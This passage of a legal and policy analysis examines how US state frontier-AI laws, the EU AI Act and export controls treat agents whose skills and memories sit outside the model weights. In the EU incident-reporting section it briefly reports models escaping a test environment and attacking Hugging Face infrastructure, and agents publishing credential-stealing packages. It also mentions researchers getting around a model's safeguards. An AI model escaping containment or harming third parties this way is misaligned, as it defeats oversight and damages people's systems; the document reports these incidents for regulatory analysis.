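where C is training compute, I is the inference compute spent on a typical task, I₀ is a standard amount, and a sets how much extra inference is worth. Suppose that a hundredfold increase in inference is worth a tenfold increase in training, which makes a equal to 0.5. Case A's company would then cross 10^26 if its agent spent about eight times the standard amount on each task. The value of a is invented. A real one would differ between tasks, and it would be close to zero for the hacking challenges on which extra attempts hardly helped.

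One advantage of this measure is that a regulator reading a chip's counters or a cloud company's bills would no longer have to separate training from inference, which reinforcement learning has already made hard.

But E would usually fall when a skill library makes an agent more capable. Suppose Case A's agent initially uses the standard 400,000 tokens on each difficult form, many of them on approaches that fail. After a few months, the library contains the right procedure and the agent needs only 100,000. Its success rate has risen, but E has halved, from 3.6×10^25 to 1.8×10^25. Something like this happened in the CyberEvolver experiments, where the original agent used its whole budget on a failed attack and its descendant got the password in 18 steps. A store can also raise E by adding retrieved notes to the input, but the increase would depend on the length of the notes rather than their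 usefulness. In SkillsBench, the longest skill documents improved performance very little.

Watson, another critic whom Ansari cites, would replace the single number with a weighted framework covering several sources of capability, including inference. A skill library could have its own weight in that framework. To set that weight, someone would have to run the agent on the relevant tasks with and without the library, and a regulator who had those results would have little need for the compute figure.

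## Companies that build on models but train none

A lower threshold or a capability test could bring Case A's company under the state laws. Neither change would cover Case B's start-up, which trains no models, as long as those laws place their duties on whoever trains a model. The start-up belongs to a growing industry that supplies the parts of an agent other than the model.

### Who supplies the parts outside the weights

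LangGraph is an open-source framework for building agents. Mem0 sells memory as a service. ClawHub is a public registry of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent.

| Example | What it stores | Who controls the store | Whether users share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (framework) | The state of each task, and memories that carry over between conversations | The company building the agent, in a database it chooses | Only if that company sets it up that way |
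| Mem0 (memory service) | Facts that a model extracts from conversations | Mem0 runs the servers; its customer decides what to save or delete | Usually not, though a customer can file memories under an agent that many people use |
| ClawHub (skill registry) | Skill folders that their authors upload | Authors publish new versions; the registry can remove them | Yes, with anyone |
| Cursor (coding product) | Standing rules for a project, and past messages | The customer's team writes the rules; Cursor runs the service | The team shares rules that it keeps with its code |

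The publisher of a framework may never see what its users' agents remember, whereas a memory service holds that data. A registry can delete a harmful skill, but copies already downloaded remain. Case B's start-up does what Mem0 does and also turns one customer's experience into skills for the others. Neither the customers nor the model's developer has the whole library.

### Why Case B's start-up is not a frontier developer

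California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, using or intending to use more than 10^26 operations. Illinois's definition is shorter but also requires training. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads the New York law as excluding companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other developers' models, including companies that access them over the internet.

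Even if the start-up earned $5 billion a year from its skill library, the state laws would not require it to produce a framework, transparency report or incident report. The $500 million revenue threshold only separates large frontier developers from other frontier developers, and the start-up is not a frontier developer. It would become one on the day it began a training run planned to exceed 10^26 operations, even if it had no revenue.

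A penalty clause in New York's law might worry the start-up's lawyers. The law requires large frontier developers to file a statement identifying their owners and contacts. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the clause applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, and the start-up arguably operates a frontier model. But the law never defines a "large frontier model", and the penalty is for lacking a filing "as required by this section". The section requires filings only from large frontier developers.

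If a frontier developer bought the start-up, the laws would add the two companies' revenues together, but the start-up would not become a frontier developer in its own right. Something similar has happened to Cursor, which announced in August that it had become part of SpaceX, the developer of the Grok models (Cursor, 2026). The price was $60 billion, according to *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (Moon, 2026). If any Grok model took more than 10^26 operations to train, SpaceX must consider the risks of offering that model through Cursor. However, a developer's framework has to cover only its own frontier models, so SpaceX could leave out anything that Cursor's agent learned while running another company's model.

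### Fine-tuning an open-weight model

A company that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further is harder to classify. It does train a model, but the original developer did most of the training, and the company's legal status may depend on whether the law counts the original developer's compute toward the company's total.

In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Curl (2025) writes that California's statute seems to count the compute a fine-tuned model inherits from its base model, because the total includes every stage of training. Curl sees a problem either way. Airbnb extensively uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If inherited compute counts, Airbnb might become a frontier developer by fine-tuning an above-threshold model for customer service, although its core business has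 nothing to do with advancing AI. If it doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could fine-tune open models to offer abilities at or near the frontier and still escape the law.

The statutes answer this more fully than Curl suggests, because they define the model and the developer separately. A lightly tuned copy of a model above the threshold is probably still a frontier model. But in AGORA's copy of the California law, a frontier developer must have trained the model, and the definition also requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" the necessary computing power. Airbnb would have used only the computing power for its own fine-tuning, so it probably would not be a frontier developer. The specification this clause refers to could be read to include the original training run, but then the words "the person has used" would add nothing.

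New York's definition includes the same words, but Illinois's omits them. The Illinois definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without specifying whose computing power it must be. Inherited compute is therefore more likely to count in Illinois.

New York and Illinois also define "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". If an open-weight developer and a fine-tuner planned a model together, a regulator could treat them as one person and add up their compute. The regulator would find it hard to treat a company that only downloads published weights as part of such a group.

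Counting inherited compute might even bring the start-up in Case B under these laws. If skills were "material modifications" of a model, and the original training run counted towards the modifier's total, the start-up would cross the threshold with its first skill file, as would any business that gave a frontier model a memory. This is so far from what the legislatures intended that a court would probably reject at least one of the two readings.

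### What happened with Cursor

Cursor has since done what Curl described. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, continued its pretraining with an emphasis on code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), Cursor employee Lee Robinson said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining.

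If the base model, Kimi K2.5, accounts for a quarter of all the training compute, inherited compute would determine Cursor's status only if Kimi K2.5 took between 2.5×10^25 and 3.3×10^25 operations. Below that range, the combined total stays under 10^26 operations, and above it, Cursor's own share alone exceeds 10^26.

Kimi K2.5 appears to be well below the range. It has about 32 billion active parameters and went through roughly 30 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

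6 × (3.2×10^10) × (3×10^13) ≈ 5.8×10^24 operations,

or about 2.3×10^25 for Composer 2 as a whole. These are rough estimates, but the total would have to be wrong by a factor of four to matter. Composer 2 doesn't make Cursor a frontier developer on either reading. With the threshold of 10^25 that Anthropic recommends, it would do so on both, because Cursor's own share comes to about 1.7×10^25. For this company, the level of the threshold matters more than the rule on inheritance.

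Inheriting the original model's training compute matters most for a company that adds very little of its own. If a firm uses 10^22 operations to fine-tune an open model that took 2×10^26 to train, it has contributed 0.005% of the total. It is a frontier developer only if it inherits the rest.

### Curl's middle path

Curl would count the cumulative compute for the model but limit the term "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. That definition would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. He admits this approach has its own ambiguities but prefers it to the worst results of the other two rules.

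The main ambiguity is what makes an AI development business substantial. The same company could qualify by one measure, such as revenue from AI, but not by another, such as the size of its research staff or its spending on training. Before its sale, Cursor could have called itself a software company that trained models to improve its editor. The definition is also neither simple to apply nor verifiable by outsiders, two qualities that the California Department of Technology has to favour.

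Someone would still have to find out how much compute it took to train the base model. Curl notes that Alibaba did not disclose the figure for Qwen, so companies building on it and regulators may not know whether it passes the threshold. Even learning which base model a company used can be difficult. Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 did not name Kimi K2.5, and users identified it from a model name in the software's traffic.

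Curl also writes that the department can update the definition, but only the Legislature can do that. His proposal does not address Case B, since a start-up with no training run has no compute to add to anyone else's.

California's vetoed SB 1047 assigned responsibility for fine-tuned models according to the scale of the fine-tuning. In one version, described in a California State Assembly analysis, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model became a separate covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3×10^25 operations. In a later version, described in Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the fine-tuner was responsible if it spent at least $10 million, and the original developer was responsible otherwise. This rule avoids treating a company like Airbnb as a frontier developer for a small project, while keeping some company responsible for every copy of a covered model. However, the original developer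 may be responsible for changes it never sees. A skill library would raise this problem more often, because it can change what an agent does for far less than $10 million.

### Whether these companies should have duties

The strongest reason to leave these companies out is that they have little control over the model. Case B's start-up can't inspect how the developer trained it, change its weights or protect those weights from theft, so many of the duties in the state laws would make no sense for the start-up. Most such companies are also small, and the California Legislature wanted to spare small companies.

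The law may also reach these companies indirectly, because a model's developer can pass on requirements through its terms of use. One developer with many customers can probably write and update such terms faster than three states can amend their statutes. The law firm Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) expects the Illinois law to reshape vendor contracts and companies' incident response plans, even though its duties fall on a few very large developers.

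But not all these companies are small, as Cursor's price shows. A company can also control an agent's abilities without controlling its model. Case B's start-up decides which experiences become skills, which customers receive them and when to delete them. It can test the agent with the whole library attached, which the model's developer can't do without the start-up's help. It may also have the only complete logs of how the library grew and what the agent did with it. If a skill learned on one customer's job later helped another customer attack a hospital, investigators would need those logs to trace where the skill came from.

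The start-up's lack of control over training and weights justifies exempting it from duties on them. It is a much weaker reason to exempt the start-up from keeping logs, testing the agent or reporting serious incidents, because those duties concern things it does control. At present, the start-up may report an incident to any of the three states as a member of the public, but it doesn't have to. California must review reports from frontier developers, but only "may" review those from the public.

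### What the model's developer can see and enforce

The start-up searches its library on its own servers. The model's developer can see the notes and skills that arrive with each request, subject to any promise it has made about privacy or deleting data. It can't see the rest of the library, how the start-up chose those entries, or which customers contributed to them. If a skill includes a script that runs on the start-up's servers, the model may receive only the script's result. The developer could learn about popular skills by collecting many requests, but it could easily miss a dangerous skill that the start-up rarely loads.

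How much the developer can see or do depends on how the service gets its model.

| Source of the model | What the developer sees of the store | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own servers | Entries included in each request | Filter requests, set contract terms, close the account |
| Another company's servers | Usually nothing directly | Set terms for the host and rely on it to enforce them |
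| Downloaded weights on the service's own servers | Nothing | Enforce the licence, if it learns of a breach |

According to a Moonshot statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through a host, Fireworks AI, under an authorised commercial partnership, and Fireworks provided the platform for both reinforcement learning and inference. Moonshot's licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Displaying the name credits Moonshot but gives it no information about what a customer's agent has learned.

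A developer that runs the model itself has much more power. It can block a request that contains attack code, whether the code came from a user or a stored skill. It could also write a contract that requires the start-up to keep logs, allow audits, test its library and report incidents. The state laws don't require such a contract, and a developer that competes for customers may hesitate to demand one.

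Closing the start-up's account would end its access to that model, but the start-up would still have its library. It could connect the library to a competitor's model or to open weights, and the experiments on transferring memories suggest that the library could keep much of its value. A service that already divides its work among several developers' models would lose even less, and each of those developers would have seen only part of its activity.

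These limits also affect the duties that developers already have. The newsletter post *More on SB 53* asks whether the original developer must update its transparency report after an unaffiliated company substantially modifies the model, perhaps without telling anyone. The duty applies when a frontier developer deploys a modified version, so a developer that has deployed only its original model probably has nothing to update. It must still report critical safety incidents involving its model, including those in other companies' products. But California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and the start-up has no statutory duty to tell it. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. The developer could blame the start-up's skill library, even though the law places no duties on the start-up.

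## Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The state laws place no duties on Case B's start-up, because it doesn't train a model. The European Union's AI Act might, because it regulates AI systems as well as models, and a company can provide a system without training a model. But the Act's rules for models and systems apply under different conditions, and some external stores meet neither set.

Legislators first wrote the Act for systems with a specific purpose and added the section on models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, which calls the resulting distinction between models and systems "somewhat artificial". The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI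 Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The main duties on systems, which concern "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, do not apply yet.

### The two definitions

*Article 3* of the Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as content or decisions. An agent that writes and reuses its own skills adapts after deployment, and the definition doesn't depend on where the software stores what it has learned. Case A's agent and Case B's service are both AI systems.

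The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a rough test. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. Training Case A's model took 360 times that many operations. A model that can only transcribe speech would not qualify, however much computation its training took.

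The Act has no standalone definition of "AI model". Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describe models as essential components that need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. A skill library seems to be one of those further components. The Commission takes a broad view of a model's lifecycle, which includes everything the provider does to develop the model after the large pretraining run, before or after release. But the techniques it mentions, such as distillation and merging, all produce new weights.

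The rules for models apply to Case A's company even if it sells only the agent. If a provider builds its own model into its own system and sells the system in the EU, the model also counts as being on the market. The European Commission likewise applies the rules for both models and systems to agents in general, rather than treating agents as a separate category, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself a system.

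### Systemic risk above and below the threshold

The Act places its heaviest model duties on models with "systemic risk", which include any model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51, the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Case A's model is above this threshold, so the company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing it or of learning that the model will cross it, which may be before training has finished.

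The Act follows its presumption with a second stage, which the American laws lack. When a company notifies the Commission, it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission advises it to submit any information that bears on capability, including benchmark results and "expected tool use". If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the company must notify it again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. A company that succeeded because its bare model scored poorly would arguably have to do so if it then released a skill library that made the agent as capable as the best.

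In the second stage, the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, using criteria in an annex to the Act. It could do this to Case A's model even if the model had taken only 9×10^24 operations to train. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the training compute and the types of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111* adds the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and "the tools it has access to". In its guidance on agents, the Commission writes that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". A skill that contains a script is a tool in the ordinary sense. A store of plain notes fits the wording less well, but it could still count if it lets the agent work longer without help.

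Designation has two weaknesses as a way of covering external stores. First, the Commission must choose to act, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, so someone must first notice what the store has added. Second, designation attaches to the model, although the same model may have different tools in every product. If Case B's start-up built a remarkable library around a modest model, the Commission could designate the model, but the duties would fall on the model's developer and would also cover the model's use in products without a library.

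The Commission can itself change the test, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold and add benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant advances, but does not mention scaffolds or skills. A benchmark would still account for these if testers ran it with the agent's library attached.

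### What counts as training compute

The Commission's general rule for the systemic-risk threshold is that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This is broader than the wording of the American laws. The Commission bases this rule on a recital about activities intended to improve the model "prior to deployment", such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

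Providers may leave out computation for evaluations, for training the larger model used in distillation, and for research that improves the model only through "lessons learnt by humans". The last exclusion would not apply if the agent in Case A wrote a starter library before release, because the library's lessons would not come from humans. The general rule might then require the company to count the computation used to write the library. Computation for skills from customers' jobs is easier to leave out, since the agent writes those skills after deployment.

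The answer makes no practical difference to Case A, because writing the library takes 0.06% of the European compute threshold, far less than the error the Commission allows in estimates.

For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, so a skill library adds nothing to the total.

### The one-third rule

A company that modifies another company's model may become the provider of the modified model. The Commission considers this justified only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it asks whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute. For Case A's model, the limit is

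(3.6×10^25) ÷ 3 = 1.2×10^25 operations.

The table shows how far a customer of Case A's company could go before reaching it. The second row assumes that running the model to write skills counts, which favours coverage.

| What the customer does | Tokens | Operations | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes the model on its own records | 10 billion | 1.8×10^22 | 0.15% |
| Has the agent write a skill library | 10 billion | 6×10^21 | 0.05% |
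| Trains the model up to the limit | 6.7 trillion | 1.2×10^25 | 100% |

The customer could write 2,000 such libraries without becoming a model provider. Ordinary fine-tuning also stays far below the threshold, as the European Commission intended. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission describes the threshold as high and expects most modifications to fall below it.

Under the Commission's reasoning, attaching a skill library to a model is integration into an AI system, not modification of the model. One could argue that a library should count as a modification if it greatly improves the model's capabilities, since the compute figure is only an indicator of a significant change. But the Commission assumes that modifying a model means training it further. It chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation, and it suggests that control over the weights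 may help to show who has modified a model. It also separates modification from integration when it writes of companies modifying a model "with or without integrating it into an AI system".

If a company can't find out or estimate how much compute went into training the original model, the Commission replaces the limit with a fixed figure. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 operations. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave its customers with a lower limit. For the model behind Case B's service, which took more than 10^26 operations to train, the limit would fall by a factor of at least ten.

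The American laws leave open whether a company must count the compute used to train the model it starts from. Under the EU guidelines, the company must add that compute to the new model's total. By the rough estimates given earlier for Composer 2, Cursor's own training used about 1.7×10^25 operations, nearly nine times the one-third limit, and the combined total was about 2.3×10^25. If those estimates are right and Cursor offers the model in the EU, it is the provider of a model presumed to have systemic risk.

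Case B's start-up could become a model provider without doing any training, but only in an unusual situation. The Commission would treat it as the model's provider if it obtained the model outside the EU from a developer that had clearly excluded the model's use on the EU market, and then sold its service in the EU anyway.

### Testing a model and updating its report

The provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The Commission expects the risk assessment to continue throughout the model's lifecycle, whereas the American laws require a new transparency report only for a new deployment. The assessment must include risks that come from using the model, so Case A's company has to consider what the model can do with a growing library, even if the library isn't legally part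 of the model.

The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice contains more detailed commitments. The Commission has approved the Code as a way to demonstrate compliance. Signing is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must show compliance another way. LawAI notes that, for signatories, the Commission will focus on whether they follow the Code.

The chapter commits signatories to testing that brings out a model's full abilities, for example by adjusting the scaffold, the tools and the inference compute. The test conditions should match the provider's expected use of the model, with equivalent scaffolding and tools. For Case A, this means testing the model inside the company's agent with the skill library attached.

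Later changes can require an update to the Model Report, the document in which a signatory explains to the Commission's AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The chapter's examples include:

- a material change in capabilities through further training, access to additional tools or more inference compute;
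- a material change in how people use the model or how companies integrate it into systems;
- a serious incident or near miss.

A provider that makes such a change deliberately must finish the update before the change reaches the market. The company in Case A would therefore have to reassess its model before adding a skill library that materially increased the model's risks. OpenAI's commitment to update a model's report after risky new integrations closely follows this rule.

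Gradual growth is harder to address, because no single saved file undermines the justification. The chapter partly addresses it by requiring an update at least every six months for a provider's most capable models, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed. Relevant changes can include access to tools, so a company whose library had doubled would find that exception difficult to use. The company still judges whether a change is material. The AI Office may question that judgment, but CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and keeps its formal powers for when those fail.

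The duty to protect the model explicitly covers its physical infrastructure, but not skills or memories. If a thief copied Case A's library but not the weights, the duty might not apply.

### Serious incidents

The late addition of models to the Act has already caused difficulty with incident reporting. The Act's definition of a "serious incident" refers only to AI systems and covers death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LawAI points out that "property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading the attack would not count as a serious incident.

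The Commission's guidelines, which bind neither companies nor courts, fill this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not a May incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

An incident can count under the definition if the model led to the harm directly or indirectly, so Case A's company would still have to report a serious attack even if a skill saved in an external store had supplied the decisive step. Case B's start-up would not have this duty, because it is not the model's provider.

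### When an agent becomes high-risk

The rules for systems depend mainly on what a system is for. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the requirements. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an amendment to the Act has postponed the starting dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

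An agent that only fills in customs forms for shipping firms is probably not high-risk, but a general agent might be. Under the draft guidelines, published in May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the agent sorting job applications. Case A's company would have to exclude high-risk uses clearly in all its materials or meet the high-risk duties. The guidelines will not be binding even when final, but if courts agreed with them, many general agents would count as high-risk.

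A customer can also turn a general system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a company that licenses a general chat system and builds a tool on it to rank job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not changed the technology. The position is less clear if personnel staff merely use the chat system to summarise CVs.

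Schnurr argues that agents make this harder because they may take up high-risk work that nobody deployed them to do. A shared skill library adds to the problem, since one customer's agent might save a method for ranking CVs and another customer's agent might load it in response to a vague request to "deal with these applications". The legal test depends on someone having modified the intended purpose, but here nobody decided to do so. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the draft guidelines cover agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. This helps to classify the system, but it doesn't determine whether the agent's provider or the customer is responsible.

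### Changes to a high-risk system

Once a system is high-risk, the Act deals with external stores much better than the American laws do. A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment. The term means a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 128 Reassessment of conformity in the event of significant system changes* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, so the term isn't limited to changes in weights. Schnurr lists new tools, additional data sources, agent scaffolding and revised system prompts among the changes that could alter a system's risks.

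Suppose Case A's company sells a version of its agent for recruitment. If the company adds a tool that analyses applicants' video recordings, and the original assessment did not anticipate this, the change is probably substantial. If the agent rewrites its own scaffold so that a person no longer reviews rejected applications, the change affects human oversight and is also substantial.

The Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn: a change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and described it in the technical documentation (*Article 43.4*, myctrl.tools). The recital's definition of learning, "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", describes an agent that saves skills as well as one that updates its weights.

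The company can't list skills that its agent has yet to write, but it could set limits on them. It might let the agent save notes on the layout of CVs but not on how to score applicants, forbid it to add tools, and require accuracy to stay within a set range for different groups. Anything the agent learned within those limits would need no new assessment. Schnurr observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment, and a very broad one could cover almost anything the agent later learned.

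*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. A skill library has an advantage over continual training here, because the company can record when the agent added each file and delete any that cause problems. But a list of files doesn't show how the agent's behaviour has changed. For example, in the SkillsBench experiment with self-written skills, agents often never opened the files they had.

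Minor updates can also add up to a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether they have, while acknowledging that this would add to the cost of compliance. Such a check would suit a store that grows by one file at a time. Without it, the provider could compare each new skill only with the previous version of the library and never find a substantial change.

Article 15 of the Act contains a separate rule on feedback loops. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for later operations. This description closely fits a memory store. If the recruitment agent notes that a firm rejected several applicants with career breaks, the scaffold may put that note into the model's input for the next applicant, and the resulting rejection may produce another note. The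 company would have to prevent or correct this, even though the weights never change. But the rule is about bias, so it would not require the company to check whether the store had made the agent better at hacking.

### A general agent with someone else's store

The Act covers general agents least when they are not high-risk and depend on a third party's store. Suppose Case B's start-up sells its service for everyday office work and clearly excludes every high-risk use. It provides an AI system, so it must respect the Act's bans on practices such as harmful manipulation, and transparency rules apply if its agent deals with people or generates content. The Act does not require it to test the skill library for dangerous capabilities, record how the library grows, or report an attack in which a skill played a part. For systems that are not high-risk, the Commission's guidance is that "in principle,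 the evolution of an AI system does not have legal implications".

The developer of the frontier model must assess systemic risks, including those from products built on the model, but largely without seeing the start-up's library. The Act requires the developer to give companies like the start-up information about the model, but does not require those companies to provide any in return. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a third party to tell the original provider about a modification, and doubts that a provider with many customers could monitor all their uses of the model.

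The Act has a partial remedy for high-risk systems. A company that supplies a tool, service or component for such a system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. If a recruitment firm built the start-up's memory service into its product, the start-up would have to help the firm show that the product complied. A similar agreement between the start-up and the model's developer would let the developer test the model with the library attached, but the Act doesn't require one for a general agent.

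Extending the duties could affect many companies, because almost every office assistant will soon have some memory. Schnurr warns that overly broad rules on modifications could discourage companies from improving their systems. A duty limited to stores that materially increase systemic risk would affect far fewer companies, although someone would still have to run tests to identify those stores.

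The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary" and has sought outside help with evaluating agents' safety and security. It has also been preparing guidelines on how companies in the supply chain share responsibility. The guidelines can clarify existing duties but can't create a new one for the start-up. The Commission can add new uses to the high-risk list, subject to conditions in the Act, but a general agent with a large memory is not a use. Legislators would probably have to amend the Act to cover it.

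## Export controls on weights, prompts, skills and scaffolds

Neither the American state laws nor the EU AI Act limits where Case B's start-up may send copies of its skill library. Export control law could, because it regulates the transfer of particular items abroad, regardless of who made them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Export Administration Regulations, which cover ordinary goods and "dual-use" items with both civilian and military uses. The State Department has separate rules for weapons.

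### Software, technology and what counts as an export

The regulations divide items into commodities, software and technology. Software means programs, or instructions that a computer can execute or that someone can convert into executable form. Technology means know-how. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the statutory definition as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a commodity, software or other technology. A procedure for etching a chip fits this definition. Advice on getting a customs form past a particular port probably doesn't, even if it is valuable.

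BIS keeps a list of controlled items, and an exporter may need a licence for a listed item, depending on its destination. Most unlisted items need no licence unless the exporter knows they are meant for a prohibited end use, such as making chemical weapons, or a prohibited end user, such as a Chinese military-intelligence agency. BIS can also tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular transaction needs a licence.

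A company exports software when it sends code abroad. Offering the software for download outside the country also counts, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Revealing technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is usually an export too (a "deemed export"). But BIS has long held that a foreigner who uses software on an American server receives no export, though only if they can't download the software and don't receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

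The regulations don't apply to most published material, meaning software or technology that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction. A file on a public website normally qualifies, with exceptions such as some encryption software. Requiring a licence would achieve little when a foreign buyer could download the same file free, and restricting publication also raises free-speech problems.

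### The entry for model weights

BIS has written only one list entry for model weights, 4E091, which it created in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule also restricted advanced chips. In the list's numbering, 4 stands for computers and E for technology, so BIS classified weights as know-how rather than software.

The entry covered weights trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold used in the state laws. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), companies would have needed a licence to export them to any country, and BIS would have reviewed every application with a presumption of denial. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the rule excluded open-weight models and closed models below the threshold, but covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American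 technology.

Case A's model would have been exempt, with or without its skill library. The model behind Case B's service would have been covered if its weights were closed, but the start-up doesn't hold those weights and could have sent its library abroad without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud companies to be suspicious when helping certain foreign customers train a model covered by the entry. That warning concerned training, so it didn't cover a customer whose agent was only filling a memory store.

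The entry never had any practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). The entry stayed in the regulations until BIS formally removed it on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

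### Controls since the rescission

BIS has not replaced it with another entry for weights. Its November 2026 rule focuses on chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. In the text of the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says it aims to prevent such companies from using the chips remotely to train or run advanced models.

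The rule defines "significant" as a total processing performance above 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At half their peak speed, 760 chips would take about three years to train Case A's model, but less than five hours to process the 10 billion tokens needed to write its skill library. Generating text is usually less efficient than training, but even at a tenth of that speed the job would take less than two days. The rule can therefore slow the training of a large model, but it does very little to stop a foreign company from building a store around an open-weight model it already has.

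For eighteen days in June 2026, the Commerce Department also controlled two models directly. Researchers had reportedly found a way around safeguards that kept users from Anthropic's most powerful hacking capabilities. On 12 June the department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including the company's own foreign employees, could access its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department exempted some trusted users of Mythos on 26 June and lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

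The letter departed from earlier practice in several ways. Mayer Brown notes that it appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas earlier controls applied to weights or source code, and that it treated access over the internet as an export. The letter also didn't identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* adds that such letters usually concern dealings with particular parties, but this one covered every foreign national in the world.

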